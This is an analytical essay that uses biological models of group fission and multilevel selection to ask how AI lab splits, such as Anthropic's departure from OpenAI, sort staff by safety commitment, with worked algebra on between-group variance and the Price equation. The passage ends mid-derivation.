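# When AI labs split: sorting by safety commitment and the founder effects that follow

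## What does it mean for a group to reproduce by splitting?

In December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that its vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". Five months later Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" and said it had raised $124 million. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) found that all but one of its publicly listed employees had worked at OpenAI.

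Biologists who study animals that live in groups use the word fission for the lasting division of one group into two or more, each made up of members of the original. In many models, groups reproduce by fission. In *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities*, for instance, a group that reproduces breaks into a parental group and one or more offspring groups. The same labels fit companies well enough. Here, OpenAI is the parent lab and Anthropic is the daughter lab.

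A biologist would then ask whether the leavers were a random sample of the people at OpenAI. Fission is random with respect to a trait if the trait has nothing to do with who leaves, and assortative if the leavers differ systematically from the stayers in that trait. Random fission is the null model, the baseline for comparison.

A split can be random with respect to one trait and heavily sorted by another, so we need to specify which trait we mean. This report focuses on safety commitment, meaning willingness to give up speed, money or position to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they have to rely on proxies such as a person's job, signed letters or stated reasons for leaving.

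The people who left OpenAI were hand-picked rather than a random sample. *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 of Kevin Roose's reporting for *The Atlantic*, describes the seven founders discussing in a secret group chat which researchers to take, and later bargaining with OpenAI over how many. But a hand-picked group may share many things besides a commitment to safety, such as a team, a friendship or a grudge. The Decoder lists personal grievances and status among the causes of the rift, along with the dispute over caution and speed.

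### Variation within groups and between them

A hypothetical lab has 100 people, 20 of whom have a strong safety commitment. There is only one group, so all the variation in this trait lies within it. Then 20 people leave to start their own lab. If they leave at random, about 4 of them will have the trait, as will about 16 of the 80 who stay. Both labs are then at about 20%, so the variation still lies within the labs rather than between them.

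Suppose instead that 16 of the 20 leavers have the trait. Then 80% of the new lab has it, and the old lab's share drops to 5%. Nobody changed their mind, and the two labs together still hold 20 committed people out of 100. But a little over half of the total variance in the trait is now between-group variance, meaning that it comes from the difference between the two labs' averages.

Selection among groups can act only on this portion. Suppose the new lab doubles in size with its composition unchanged while the old lab stays the same size. After the random split, the committed share of the whole population stays at 20%, as it would if the old lab grew instead. After the sorted split, the share rises to 30% if the new lab doubles and falls to 13% if the old lab does. Sorting therefore makes the trait's share depend on which lab grows, but does not itself favour the trait.

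Multilevel selection is selection that acts at once among individuals within groups and among the groups themselves. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (Marín, 2026) describes the textbook case, altruism, in which selfish individuals outdo altruists inside each group, but groups with more altruists contribute more offspring to the next generation. Safety commitment, as defined above, also requires its holder to give something up, so the altruism case is the relevant one. Multilevel selection was disreputable in biology for decades, and some biologists remain sceptical. The review found 280 empirical studies in support, but "support" means only that a study explicitly measured selection at several levels (preprint by Marín, Clark and colleagues). Some of the studies found that the higher level mattered little.

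Selection among groups can be stronger when the groups differ more. *The efficacy of group selection is increased by coexistence dynamics within groups* (2012) reports the usual conclusion that groups must therefore form in some non-random way before selection among them has any significant effect. The paper argues that this conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that one type always drives out the other inside a group. One non-random way is for similar individuals to seek each other out. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* notes that when altruists associate with altruists, groups vary more and selection on them is stronger. Relatives can also stay together, as when a village divides along family lines, which anthropologists call lineal fission. Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection* reports the view of the biologists David Sloan Wilson and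 Edward O. Wilson that kinship matters because it increases the genetic variation among groups.

Random fission does not make identical daughters, however. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, simulate groups that split roughly as if every member flipped a coin to choose a side, with an adjustable amount of randomness. The more randomness there is, the more the two daughters tend to differ. The coin flips mostly cancel out in groups of around 100, but not among a handful of founders. Seven people chosen at random from the imaginary lab of 100 will include no committed person about one time in five. About one time in seven they will include three or more, which is at least double the rate in the parent lab.

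Anthropic had seven founders, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. A founder effect is the lasting mark that a few unrepresentative founders leave on a new group, and sampling luck alone can produce one. A moderately lopsided founding team is therefore weak evidence of sorting. Ruling out luck would take a very lopsided team or a larger number of people leaving.

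### Four kinds of departure

People often leave AI labs, but most departures are not fission. If 20 people leave a 100-person lab and 16 of them are committed to safety, the lab's committed share falls from 20% to 5% wherever they go. Their destination affects only what happens outside the lab.

| What the 20 leavers do | What happens elsewhere | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Found a new lab | A lab appears with 80% committed | 80% against 5% |
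| Join one existing rival (100 people, 20 committed) | The rival rises to 30% | 30% against 5% |
| Scatter, one each, to 20 labs like that rival | No lab moves by a full percentage point | About 20% against 5% |
| Leave the industry | No lab gains anyone | 20% against 5%, with 16 fewer committed people in the industry |

Founding a new lab is the only one of these that counts as fission, and it produces by far the widest gap. It also creates an organisation where the committed people are a majority and can set the rules, which 16 people spread over 20 companies cannot do.

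Joining an existing rival is migration. In biology, migration usually makes groups more alike, because migrants bring their old group's mix of traits into the new one. It widens the gap in the table only because those migrants are so unrepresentative of the lab they left. If 20 ordinary employees of the depleted parent lab later moved to the new lab, only one would likely have the trait, and the share of employees with the trait at the new lab would fall from 80% to about 43%.

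Scattering still creates a difference between labs, but all of it comes from the parent lab's loss. Leaving the industry has the same effect, but it also makes the trait rarer overall. In an industry made up of the parent and one such rival, the trait's share would fall from 20% to 13%.

Reports that count only exits cannot separate these cases. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) relayed an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left within months. That figure measured the parent lab's loss, but not whether the leavers had gathered anywhere. For the earlier departures, a commenter in the online discussion thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* gave a rough answer, putting the share of named leavers who ended up at Anthropic at 90%. One who did not, Jacob Jackson, had left for his own project.

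People move freely across these lines. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI from doing harm, and both left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever went on to found a new company, Safe Superintelligence, while Leike joined an existing one, Anthropic. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic that August and within about half a year had moved again, to a start-up led by Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive. Fortune (2025) reported that the start-up was also hiring from Google DeepMind and Character AI. A new company that draws on several parents is only partly a product of fission, and it can bring together people whom earlier moves had separated.

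### Where the comparison with living groups fails

Companies are not organisms, and four differences matter enough to state before any of the theory goes to work on them.

After a split, people still choose where to work and labs still choose whom to hire. Fortune (2024) described AI professionals weighing how seriously a company takes safety when they decide where to work, with Anthropic benefiting most so far. This sorting can continue for years without a second split, so a difference between two labs today may not date from the founding.

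Opinions also change, so knowing what people believed in 2020 does not establish what they believe now. In the simulations of Ispolatov and colleagues, an individual's level of cooperation stays fixed for life, and a group's average changes only because some members multiply and others die. An employee, by contrast, may become more or less cautious after a promotion, a grant of shares or a surprising experiment. Whole companies change too. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, portrays Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company in a bitter split with the safety movement that helped to create it.

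Biologists speak of group heritability when offspring groups tend to resemble their parent groups in some group-level trait. In animals, genes produce much of this resemblance, but a company has to produce it through hiring, training, habit and written rules. Selection is still possible in principle, and the glossary in Marín includes cultural multilevel selection, in which cultural transmission takes the place of genetic material. But cultural transmission can be very faithful or very poor, so we need evidence about the particular case to know how well traits are passed on.

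Assortative fission makes the daughter lab unlike its parent from the first day, so the resemblance that matters afterwards is between the daughter and its own earlier self. Anthropic shows some of the ways a lab can maintain that resemblance. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, still lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, with a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust taking over once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the rules could outlive the founders without passing on the safety commitment that set them apart.

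The word "reproduce" fits companies badly. In the fragmentation model above, groups that do well grow larger and can split more often. Human groups seldom split because they are doing well. *Causes, Consequences, and Kin Bias of Human Group Fissions* (2014), which reviews ethnographic records, finds that internal political conflict drives most fissions of human communities, with scarcity of resources second. The OpenAI split looks like a case of political conflict. The number of daughter labs would therefore be a poor measure of a lab's success. Growth in staff, money or influence is a better measure, but it also needs careful interpretation, because the imaginary lab above doubled by copying its own composition, while a real lab has to recruit, often from its competitors.

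### What carries over, and what needs evidence

Total variation can still be divided into a part within groups and a part between them. This is arithmetic, so it works for companies as it does for villages or jars of marbles, and it doesn't depend on genes or on why people left.

Any claim about selection among labs can also be restated as a claim about people whose prospects depend on their colleagues. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, compare two ways of describing a population that lives in groups. One assigns success only to individuals and treats the group as part of each individual's surroundings. The other assigns an output to the whole group and then records how its members share it. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith show that the numbers in either description convert exactly into those in the other, so someone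 who dislikes treating a lab as a unit of selection can use the individual description and lose nothing in the mathematics.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith also show that the equations give the mix of types only one step ahead, based on the current make-up of the groups and how well each type does in each kind of group. Predicting further ahead requires knowing how the next set of groups forms. For AI labs, that means knowing who leaves with whom and who gets hired afterwards, year after year, and no theorem supplies that information.

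Whether inheritance and selection are present is therefore an empirical question, and either could be missing. *How Language and Human Altruism Evolved Hand in Hand* argues that natural selection can adapt groups only if the groups vary, selection operates among them, and the traits that make some groups fitter are stable enough to pass on. Many primate groups, including chimpanzee groups, meet the first two conditions but not the third. Likewise, AI labs might differ visibly and compete hard, yet lose their differences before competition can act on them.

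## How much difference between groups does a split create?

Labs can only lose a difference that existed when they split, so it helps to know how large it was then. Calculating it takes some algebra but no assumptions about biology or anyone's motives.

Suppose each person in a group of N people scores 1 if they have the trait and 0 if they don't, so the average score, q, is the share of people with the trait. A fraction p of the group leaves. Let a be the share with the trait among the leavers, b the share among the stayers, and D = a − b.

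Everyone either leaves or stays, so the two shares, weighted by headcount, must average out to the old share:

pa + (1−p)b = q

Rearranging this puts the leavers' average (1−p)D above q and the stayers' average pD below it. The smaller party always ends up further from the old average. Between-group variance is the average squared distance of the two group averages from q, again weighted by headcount:

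p × [(1−p)D]² + (1−p) × [pD]² = p(1−p)D²

The same formula holds for a trait that comes in degrees, with averages in place of shares. The factor p(1−p) peaks at 0.25 when the group splits in half and is 0.068 when 11 people leave a group of 150. For the same gap D, an even split creates about 3.7 times as much between-group variance as the departure of 11 people.

The total variance of a trait scored 0 or 1 is q(1−q), and the split does not change it. The share of the total that lies between the groups is therefore

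p(1−p)D² / [q(1−q)]

This share equals r², the squared correlation between having the trait and leaving. A fraction pa of the original group both had the trait and left. If leaving were unrelated to the trait, we would expect that fraction to be pq. The difference, pa − pq, is the covariance, and it equals p(1−p)D. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, √[p(1−p)] and √[q(1−q)], gives r, and squaring r gives the expression above. This report calls r² the sorting strength.

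Population biologists use closely related measures. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, correlates each individual's trait with the average of its group and shows that the square of that correlation is the fraction of variance among groups. With only two groups, a person's group average depends only on whether they left, so this fraction equals r². Goodnight also argues that biologists should interpret the relatedness term in the theory of altruism as this fraction, since culture, shared diseases and the policing of nonconformists can raise it as well as kinship. Geneticists use a similar measure called F_ST, which Whitlock and McCauley (1999), in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, define as the variance in a gene variant's frequency among populations divided by p(1 − p), where p is the variant's average frequency.

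### What luck alone produces

Random departures also create some difference, so any measured r² needs a baseline. Suppose n = pN people leave and every possible set of n leavers is equally likely. The standard result for sampling without replacement gives the variance of the leavers' average:

[q(1−q)/n] × (N−n)/(N−1)

This is also the expected value of (1−p)²D², because the leavers' average lies (1−p)D from q. Dividing by (1−p)² and simplifying gives an expected D² of q(1−q) / [p(1−p)(N−1)]. Multiplying by p(1−p) gives an expected between-group variance of q(1−q)/(N−1), which as a share of the total is

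expected r² = 1/(N−1)

The baseline depends on neither the size of the leaving party nor the rarity of the trait. A smaller party's average varies more by chance, but the party also counts for less in the variance, and the two effects cancel exactly. The baseline is 1/149, or about 0.007, for a lab of 150 people and about 0.05 for a start-up of 20.

That figure is an average, so some random splits will exceed it. In a lab of 150, roughly one random split in twenty gives an r² above about 0.026.

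If a group of N members splits at random into k pieces, the expected share of variance between the pieces is (k−1)/(N−1), which rises with the number of pieces. *An efficient method for sorting and selecting for social behaviour* (Szorkovszky, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2018) divides 160 simulated animals into 10, 16 or 20 groups. By the formula, the share expected by chance is about 6% for 10 groups of sixteen and about 12% for 20 groups of eight.

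Szorkovszky and colleagues wanted groups that differed more than this, without testing or tagging each animal. Their method scores each group as a whole, ranks the groups, randomly swaps half the members between neighbours in the ranking, and repeats. When all members contribute equally to the group's score, the variation between groups rises well above the random level and then stabilises. Strong sorting is therefore possible without identifying which individuals have the trait.

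The baseline also assumes that people leave independently of one another, which is doubtful in a company. Suppose the 150 people work in 30 teams of five, every team is either wholly committed or wholly uncommitted, and teams leave or stay as units. There are now only 30 units to shuffle, so the expected r² is 1/29, or about 0.034. That is about five times the individual baseline, even though no team chose to leave because of its views. Lineal fission has the same effect in animals, according to *Fission and the Genetic Variance Among Populations*, a study of forked fungus beetles. An r² well above 1/(N−1) therefore rules out people leaving independently at random, but they may have followed their managers or friends.

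### A lab of 150 people

Imagine a lab of 150 people of whom 45, or 30%, have a strong safety commitment. Here are two ways it might split.

| | 11 leave, all committed | 75 leave, 35 committed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed share of leavers | 100% | 46.7% |
| Committed share of stayers | 24.5% | 13.3% |
| Gap D | 0.755 | 0.333 |
| p(1−p) | 0.068 | 0.250 |
| Between-group variance | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Total variance | 0.210 | 0.210 |
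| r² | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| r² expected by chance | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Neither split looks random. If 11 people left at random, the chance that all of them were committed would be less than one in a million. The chance that a random half of the lab would include 35 or more committed people is roughly one in 100,000.

Yet most of the variance stays within the groups in both cases, 82% of it after the small walkout and 87% after the even split. All 11 people who left in the walkout are committed, but 34 of the 45 committed people are still at the old lab, and its committed share has fallen by only five and a half points.

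The even split has the lower r² but changes the parent far more, cutting its committed share by more than half. A single number can't describe both how unusual the new lab is and how much the parent has lost, so a and b are worth reporting alongside r².

As in the earlier example of 100 people, neither split changes the overall average. The two labs have 11 and 34 committed people after the walkout, and 35 and 10 after the even split, so the total is still 45 out of 150 in both cases.

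### The ceiling on r²

An r² of 0.18 is the highest value that 11 leavers could have produced, though it may look low for a walkout in which every leaver was committed.

When there are fewer leavers than committed people, sorting is strongest if every leaver is committed. Then a = 1, the stayers' share is b = (q−p)/(1−p), and the gap is D = (1−q)/(1−p). Putting this gap into the formula for r² gives

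maximum r² = p(1−q) / [q(1−p)]

This ratio is the odds of leaving, p/(1−p), divided by the odds of being committed, q/(1−q). With 11 leavers and 139 stayers, the odds of leaving are 0.079. With 45 committed people and 105 others, the odds of being committed are 0.43. The ratio is therefore 0.18.

If there are more leavers than committed people, sorting is strongest when every committed person leaves and others make up the rest of the group. The maximum r² is then the inverse of the same ratio. For the even split it is 0.43, so an r² of 0.13 is a little under a third of the maximum. An r² of 1 requires that all the committed people leave and nobody else does.

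The ceiling on r² is therefore low when the founding team is small. If seven committed founders left this lab, r² would be 0.11. With three it would be 0.05, and with one it would be less than 0.02. A low r² after a small walkout is poor evidence that the sorting was weak, so it makes sense to compare r² with its ceiling as well as with its chance baseline.

The ceiling also depends heavily on how many people at the parent lab count as committed. With the same 11 leavers, all committed, r² rises to 0.71 under a stricter definition that only 15 of the 150 people meet, and falls to 0.04 under a looser one that 100 people meet. For a real lab, the number of committed people who stayed is usually harder to learn than the number who left, so any estimate of r² should cover a range of values for q.

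### Counting people or counting labs

All these figures weight each group by its headcount. Someone might prefer to weight labs equally, for instance because each trains its own models or because each sends one representative to a meeting with regulators.

Weighting the two labs equally instead of by headcount makes no difference for the even split, since the labs are the same size. For the walkout of 11, it raises the between-group variance from 0.039 to D²/4, or 0.143. The average also changes, to 62%, because the unanimous 11-person lab now counts as much as the 139-person lab. The total variance around this new average is 0.235, of which 61% lies between the labs, compared with 18% when weighting by headcount.

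So with equal weights, the walkout looks far more divisive than the even split. The average lab also seems to have become twice as committed, although nobody's views have changed, because the 11 people who left now count for more than they did before.

Equal weighting multiplies the between-group variance of an 11-against-139 split by 3.7 whatever the gap D, even when people leave at random. An equal-weight figure therefore needs a chance baseline calculated with equal weights, because comparing it with 1/(N−1) would make a small random walkout look like sorting.

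This choice often doesn't arise in textbook genetics. Whitlock and McCauley describe the standard "island model", in which every population has the same number of individuals, so both ways of counting agree. But AI labs differ in size, and a new lab may grow quickly. If the 11-person lab grew to 139 people while staying unanimous, the headcount figure would itself rise to 0.61. Headcount is the natural choice for questions about where people work, and equal weighting for questions about what a typical lab is like.

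The number of other labs also matters. Suppose the lab of 150 is one of ten such labs, all 30% committed, and it alone has the walkout of 11. The between-group share across the whole industry is then 0.018, a tenth of the r² within the lab that split. *Fission and the Genetic Variance Among Populations* similarly finds that random fission must be common to have much effect on the genetic differences between populations. Fission can have a larger effect if populations divide unequally and the pieces are slow to grow back to full size. From field measurements of the beetles, the study estimates that about 6% of populations are newly formed by fission, and that populations do split unequally.

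### When the founders come from several parents

In the cases so far, all the founders came from one parent group. New groups often draw founders from several, and biologists worked out the consequences while studying species whose local populations keep dying out and being replaced.

Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species Subject to Frequent Local Extinctions*, compares two extreme models of how new groups form. In the propagule-pool model, all the founders of a new group come from one existing group (a propagule is a founding party). In the migrant-pool model, each founder comes at random from all the existing groups. Slatkin counts gene copies, and each founder carries two. A person has only one commitment score, so the versions below count people.

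Let k be the number of founders and F the share of variance that already lies between the existing groups. The variance among newly founded groups, as a share of total variance, is

migrant pool: 1/k

propagule pool: 1/k + (1 − 1/k)F

The term 1/k is the luck of drawing a small sample, and it appears in both models. The extra term in the propagule pool arises because the founders also bring the peculiarities of their common parent. In the migrant pool those peculiarities come from many different groups and tend to cancel. (One sentence in Slatkin's paper ranks the two models the other way round, but this is a slip, since the equations and the explanation in the same sentence both give the propagule pool the larger variance.)

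Most real cases fall between the two. In 1990 Whitlock and McCauley joined the extremes with a single number, φ, the probability that two founders come from the same parent group. The reasoning is simple. Draw two people at random from the founding party, allowing the same person to come up twice. With probability 1/k it is the same person, who matches themselves perfectly. Otherwise, with probability φ, the two share a parent group and resemble each other to the degree F. If they come from different groups, they resemble each other no more than strangers do. Adding up the cases gives

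1/k + φ(1 − 1/k)F

Setting φ to 0 gives Slatkin's migrant pool, and setting it to 1 gives the propagule pool. In the original genetic version, 2k replaces k.

Suppose there are 11 founders and 18% of the variance already lies between the existing labs. The formula gives 0.25 if all the founders come from one lab, 0.17 if φ is one half, and 0.09 if every founder comes from a different lab. Mixing founders from different labs therefore removes up to nearly two thirds of the expected difference. If the existing labs were all alike, F would be zero and mixing would change nothing, because there would be no differences between those labs to cancel out.

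*Extinction-Recolonization Dynamics in the Mycophagous Beetle Phalacrus-Substriatus* followed 50 local populations of a fungus-eating beetle for four years and estimated φ at 0.5. Populations averaged about 11 beetles, and founding parties averaged four. The study cites a rule of thumb that founding new groups increases the differences between populations, relative to steady migration alone, if the founders number fewer than about twice the migrants a population receives. These beetles migrate a lot, at a rate of about 37%, or four beetles per population. The threshold is therefore about eight founders, and parties of four are small enough to increase the differences.

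All of these formulas assume that founders are a random sample of the group or groups they come from, which isn't true of a new lab whose founders picked each other. Suppose two labs each have 150 people, 45 of them committed, and 11 committed people leave to start a third lab. If all 11 come from one lab, 9.2% of the variance across the three labs lies between them. If six come from one lab and five from the other, the figure is 8.9%. Mixing makes almost no difference because everyone in the new lab is committed either way. It mainly affects the parent labs, which each end up about 27% committed, whereas a single parent would have fallen to 24.5%.

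Mixing founders from different labs weakens the effect of sorting much more when only some of the founders were sorted. If the 11 committed people bring in 11 others, chosen for their skills from labs where 30% are committed, the new lab will on average be 65% committed instead of 100%. A start-up with several parent labs, like Mira Murati's, could therefore be anywhere from very distinctive to quite ordinary. This depends on whether the recruits from each parent lab were unusual in the same direction, not just on how many parent labs there were.

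Slatkin notes that most earlier analyses of group selection used the migrant pool, in which all individuals are pooled and reassigned to groups at random each generation. Goodnight, drawing on a 1978 review by the biologist Michael Wade, explains that this mixing prevents groups from building up differences over several generations, whereas propagule pools let those differences accumulate. Wade suggested this as one reason why group selection worked better in laboratory experiments, including his own with flour beetles, than early models had implied.

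Propagule pools do not always increase the differences between groups. In the model behind the formulas above, migrants arrive from an outside source whose composition never changes, and founding small groups adds chance variation. Slatkin also analyses a model with no outside source, in which new gene variants keep arising inside the groups and migrants move among them. When a group dies out, descendants of the surviving groups replace it, bringing the survivors' variants with them. Turnover in this model always leaves the groups less different than they would have been without it, and the propagule pool spreads the survivors' variants more effectively than the migrant pool does. A daughter lab can increase variety when it adds to the number of labs, but an industry could become more uniform with each founding if offshoots of one successful lab replaced every lab that failed.

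## When does added difference between groups let a costly trait spread?

A sorted split gives selection among groups something to act on, but a costly trait can still decline afterwards. The outcome depends on how much faster the committed group grows and on how much ground committed people lose inside each group. In 1972 the population geneticist George Price showed how to add these two effects together. In the notation of *The Price equation program* (2018), the equation for groups is

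Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

Here p is the share of a group's members who have the trait, and p̄ is the share in the whole population. The symbol Δ means the change over one round of growth. A group's w is its growth relative to the average, so w is 1.2 for a group that ends up 20% larger than it would have with average growth.

The first term, Cov(w, p), is the part of the change that comes from selection between groups. It is the covariance between a group's growth and its share of people with the trait. It is positive if groups with more of the trait grow faster, zero if growth is unrelated to the trait, and negative if groups with more of the trait grow more slowly.

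The second term, E(wΔp), is the average change inside the groups. Fast-growing groups count for more because more people end up in them. In the simplest biological models, this term contains only selection between individuals in the same group. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) calls it transmission bias because it covers any systematic difference between a group and its descendants. For a company, it would include hiring, resignations and changes of mind.

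Growth here means gaining members. *The efficacy of group selection is increased by coexistence dynamics within groups* distinguishes this from a second kind of group selection, in which a group's success is the number of daughter groups it produces.

### Losing in both groups and gaining overall

*Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism* (Cooper and Wallace, 2001) gives payoffs that make the equation easy to try out. Each member of a group meets another member at random. An altruist gives up c to give the other member a benefit b, while a selfish member does neither. Every member also receives a fixed payoff f from other sources, and members reproduce in proportion to their total payoff.

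Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second, and let f = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.2. In the first group, 79 of an altruist's 99 colleagues are altruists, so an altruist's average payoff is 1 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 1.60. A selfish member has 80 altruistic colleagues and does not lose the 0.20, so its average payoff is 1.81. Selfish members also do better in the second group, averaging 1.20 against 0.99 for altruists.

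| | First group | Second group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Altruists before | 80 (80%) | 20 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
| Members after | 164 | 116 | 280 |
| Altruists after | 127.8 (78.0%) | 19.8 (17.1%) | 147.7 (52.7%) |

The altruists' share falls in both groups but rises overall because the group with more altruists grows faster. In the Price equation, the first term adds 5.1 percentage points and the second subtracts 2.4, leaving a gain of 2.7. If the cost were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the overall share would fall to 49.1%.

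Sorting is strong in this example (r² = 0.36), but the gain depends on the difference in growth between the two groups. Suppose an outside limit, such as a fixed supply of food or office space, holds both groups to 140 members. The altruists' share still falls to 78.0% in one group and 17.1% in the other, and their overall share drops to 47.5%. If the altruists' group grew to only 116 while the other reached 164, their overall share would drop to 42%, and sorting would have sped up the trait's decline.

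The trait also gains if having more of it makes a group less likely to fail, or makes it leave more descendant groups by splitting.

Frank puts numbers on the effect of outside limits with a model of competition inside groups. Each member devotes some fraction of their effort to getting ahead of colleagues, and the group's output falls as the average of this fraction rises. Selection inside groups pushes the fraction up and selection among groups pushes it down, and they balance at 1 − r². (Frank's symbol for r² is r.) With an r² of 0.36, members spend 64% of their effort on beating each other. Now let outside limits weaken the link between the group's behaviour and its output to a fraction ε of its former strength. The balance becomes

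(1 − r²) / (1 − r² + εr²)

When ε is one tenth, members spend 95% of their effort on competing with each other, although r² hasn't changed. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (Frank, 2025) derives the same expression from a different assumption, that competition between groups has its full strength but happens only a fraction ε as often as competition within them. Rare contests between groups are therefore as bad for a costly trait as weak ones.

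The altruists' gain from a single split is also temporary. If the two groups in the table keep growing by the same rules and nobody moves between them, the altruists' overall share peaks at about 60% after five rounds. By then almost everyone belongs to the first group, where the selfish members' share has been rising all along, and after eleven rounds the altruists' overall share is below its initial 50%. The trait can last only if something keeps renewing the difference between groups.

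### Models in which groups keep splitting

Repeated splitting can renew the difference between groups. *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) models a population of m groups, each with at most n members. Members reproduce according to their payoffs, and their offspring stay in the group. When a group outgrows n, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits into two groups, with its members divided at random between them. Another group, chosen at random, then dies out. Groups of cooperators grow faster and so split more often, although no rule in the model favours them directly.

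Traulsen and Nowak find that selection favours cooperation if

b/c > 1 + n/m

"Favours" means a single cooperator's descendants take over the whole population more often than they would by luck alone. The result assumes that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, that splits are rare, and that groups are large and numerous.

The condition is easier to understand when rearranged as m(b − c) > nc. Because splits are rare, one type has usually taken over a group before it divides. A cooperator's descendants must therefore first take over a group of n, while each carries the disadvantage c. That group's descendants must then take over all m groups, with an advantage of b − c over groups of defectors. Larger groups make the first step harder, and having more groups increases the effect of the advantage in the second.

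The benefit must be more than twice the cost with ten groups of ten, and more than 16 times the cost with ten groups of 150, the size of the imaginary lab in the previous section. Migration raises this minimum ratio by the average number of migrants a group sends out in its lifetime, so five migrants per group would raise it from 16 to 21.

In this model, groups differ mainly because luck in who reproduces and who dies accumulates within each group over many generations. Splitting a group that has already become uniform adds no further difference. *Fission as a source of variation for group selection* (Simon, Ispolatov and Doebeli, 2024) instead treats the split itself as a source of difference. Its model sorts the parent group's members into classes by how cooperative they are, then draws at random how many of each class go to each daughter. The adjustable randomness mentioned earlier sets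 how far these draws stray from an even division, and a value of one is equivalent to assigning each member by coin flip. As long as this parameter is small, doubling it quadruples the variance between the daughters.

At values above one, members who are about equally cooperative end up on the same side more often than if each were assigned by a separate coin flip. The result is close to assortative fission, although nobody in the model chooses a side.

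Ispolatov and colleagues use this kind of split in a model where cooperation has two disadvantages. Cooperators do worse than defectors in their own group, and cooperative groups do worse than uncooperative neighbours because they also help other groups to their own detriment. The model has 1,000 groups of about 100 members, arranged in a ring. When a group splits, one daughter group stays in place and the other replaces a neighbouring group.

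Whether cooperation survives depends on which neighbour is replaced. If that neighbour is chosen at random, cooperation disappears, even with no selection inside groups and however uneven the splits are. Cooperation can persist if the daughter group replaces the worse-performing neighbour, or if a group dies first and its better-performing neighbour fills the gap. Selecting the best or worst groups from the whole ring is unnecessary and sometimes harmful. More uneven splits raise the level of cooperation, while stronger selection inside groups lowers it. On a square grid of 2,500 groups, doubling the strength of selection inside groups cut average cooperation from 0.59 to 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1.

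Daughter groups settle next to their parents, so cooperative groups cluster, and a successful one often displaces another cooperative group rather than a random one. Biologists call this the cancellation effect. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level* (2020), point out that existing models of group selection, including Traulsen and Nowak's, leave it out by assuming that every group competes equally with every other. Something similar could happen among companies. If a cautious lab grew mainly by taking staff and customers from other cautious labs, its growth would do little to spread caution.

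The size of the founding group matters too. *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities* simulates groups of cells that contain cooperators, which put themselves at a disadvantage by making something others need, and cheaters, which don't make it. Mutation turns cooperators into cheaters but not the reverse. The simulations vary the number and size of the offspring groups each parent group produces and find the highest mutation rate the population can survive.

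For groups of a single species, the best way to found new groups is to release single cells. A group founded by one cell starts out either wholly cooperative or wholly cheating, so all the variance lies between groups and selection can remove the cheating ones. Groups of interdependent species can't always do this, because one cell can't carry every species. Single-cell founders are still best if migrants can supply the missing species, but without migration, larger founding parties do better. Large parties let more cheaters through, though this matters less if bigger groups split more often. A start-up that needs researchers, engineers and fundraisers faces a similar trade-off between a complete team and a uniformly committed one.

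### Choosing one's associates

In most of these models, chance creates the differences between groups, which takes many generations. Over a single round, chance does not help a costly trait. Consider the lab of 150 people with 45 committed members. After a random split, a committed person can expect 44 out of every 149 colleagues to be committed, because they don't count themselves, while an uncommitted person can expect 45. The uncommitted therefore receive slightly more help, without the burden of giving it.

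Cooper and Wallace turn this into an exact condition for equal groups of size n that last for one round and then re-form:

[n/(n−1)] × (r² − 1/n) > c/b

In a large population divided at random into many groups, r² averages 1/n, so the left side is zero and altruism can't spread, however small its cost. It can spread only if sorting raises r² above that level. In the two groups of 100 above, the left side is 0.35, so altruism spreads if its cost is less than 35% of the benefit it gives. For large groups, the condition is close to r² > c/b.

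Comparing the colleagues of committed and uncommitted people also shows how large the benefit must be in the two sorted splits of the 150-person lab. In the walkout of 11, the average committed person has 43% committed colleagues and the average uncommitted person has 25%, so the benefit would have to be about 5.6 times the cost for the trait to gain in the next round. In the even split, it would have to be about 8.3 times the cost. Only benefits that help a person's own lab grow count here. If a lab's caution makes everyone safer, its rivals gain just as much, so that benefit doesn't help the trait spread.

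Wilson and Dugatkin (1997) argue in *Group selection and assortative interactions* that unrelated individuals can reach this level of sorting by choosing their associates. If people can tell who is altruistic, everyone wants altruistic partners, but altruists have no reason to accept selfish ones. Altruists therefore end up with each other, which leaves the selfish to associate among themselves. Bergstrom (2002) also lists assortative matching among the forces that can sustain cooperation, along with long-lasting groups and norms backed by punishment.

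The weak point is the signal by which people recognise each other. Suppose half of a large population is committed, everyone committed gives some signal, and people form two groups according to whether they give it. If a fraction f of the uncommitted people copy the signal, the sorting strength is

r² = (1 − f) / (1 + f)

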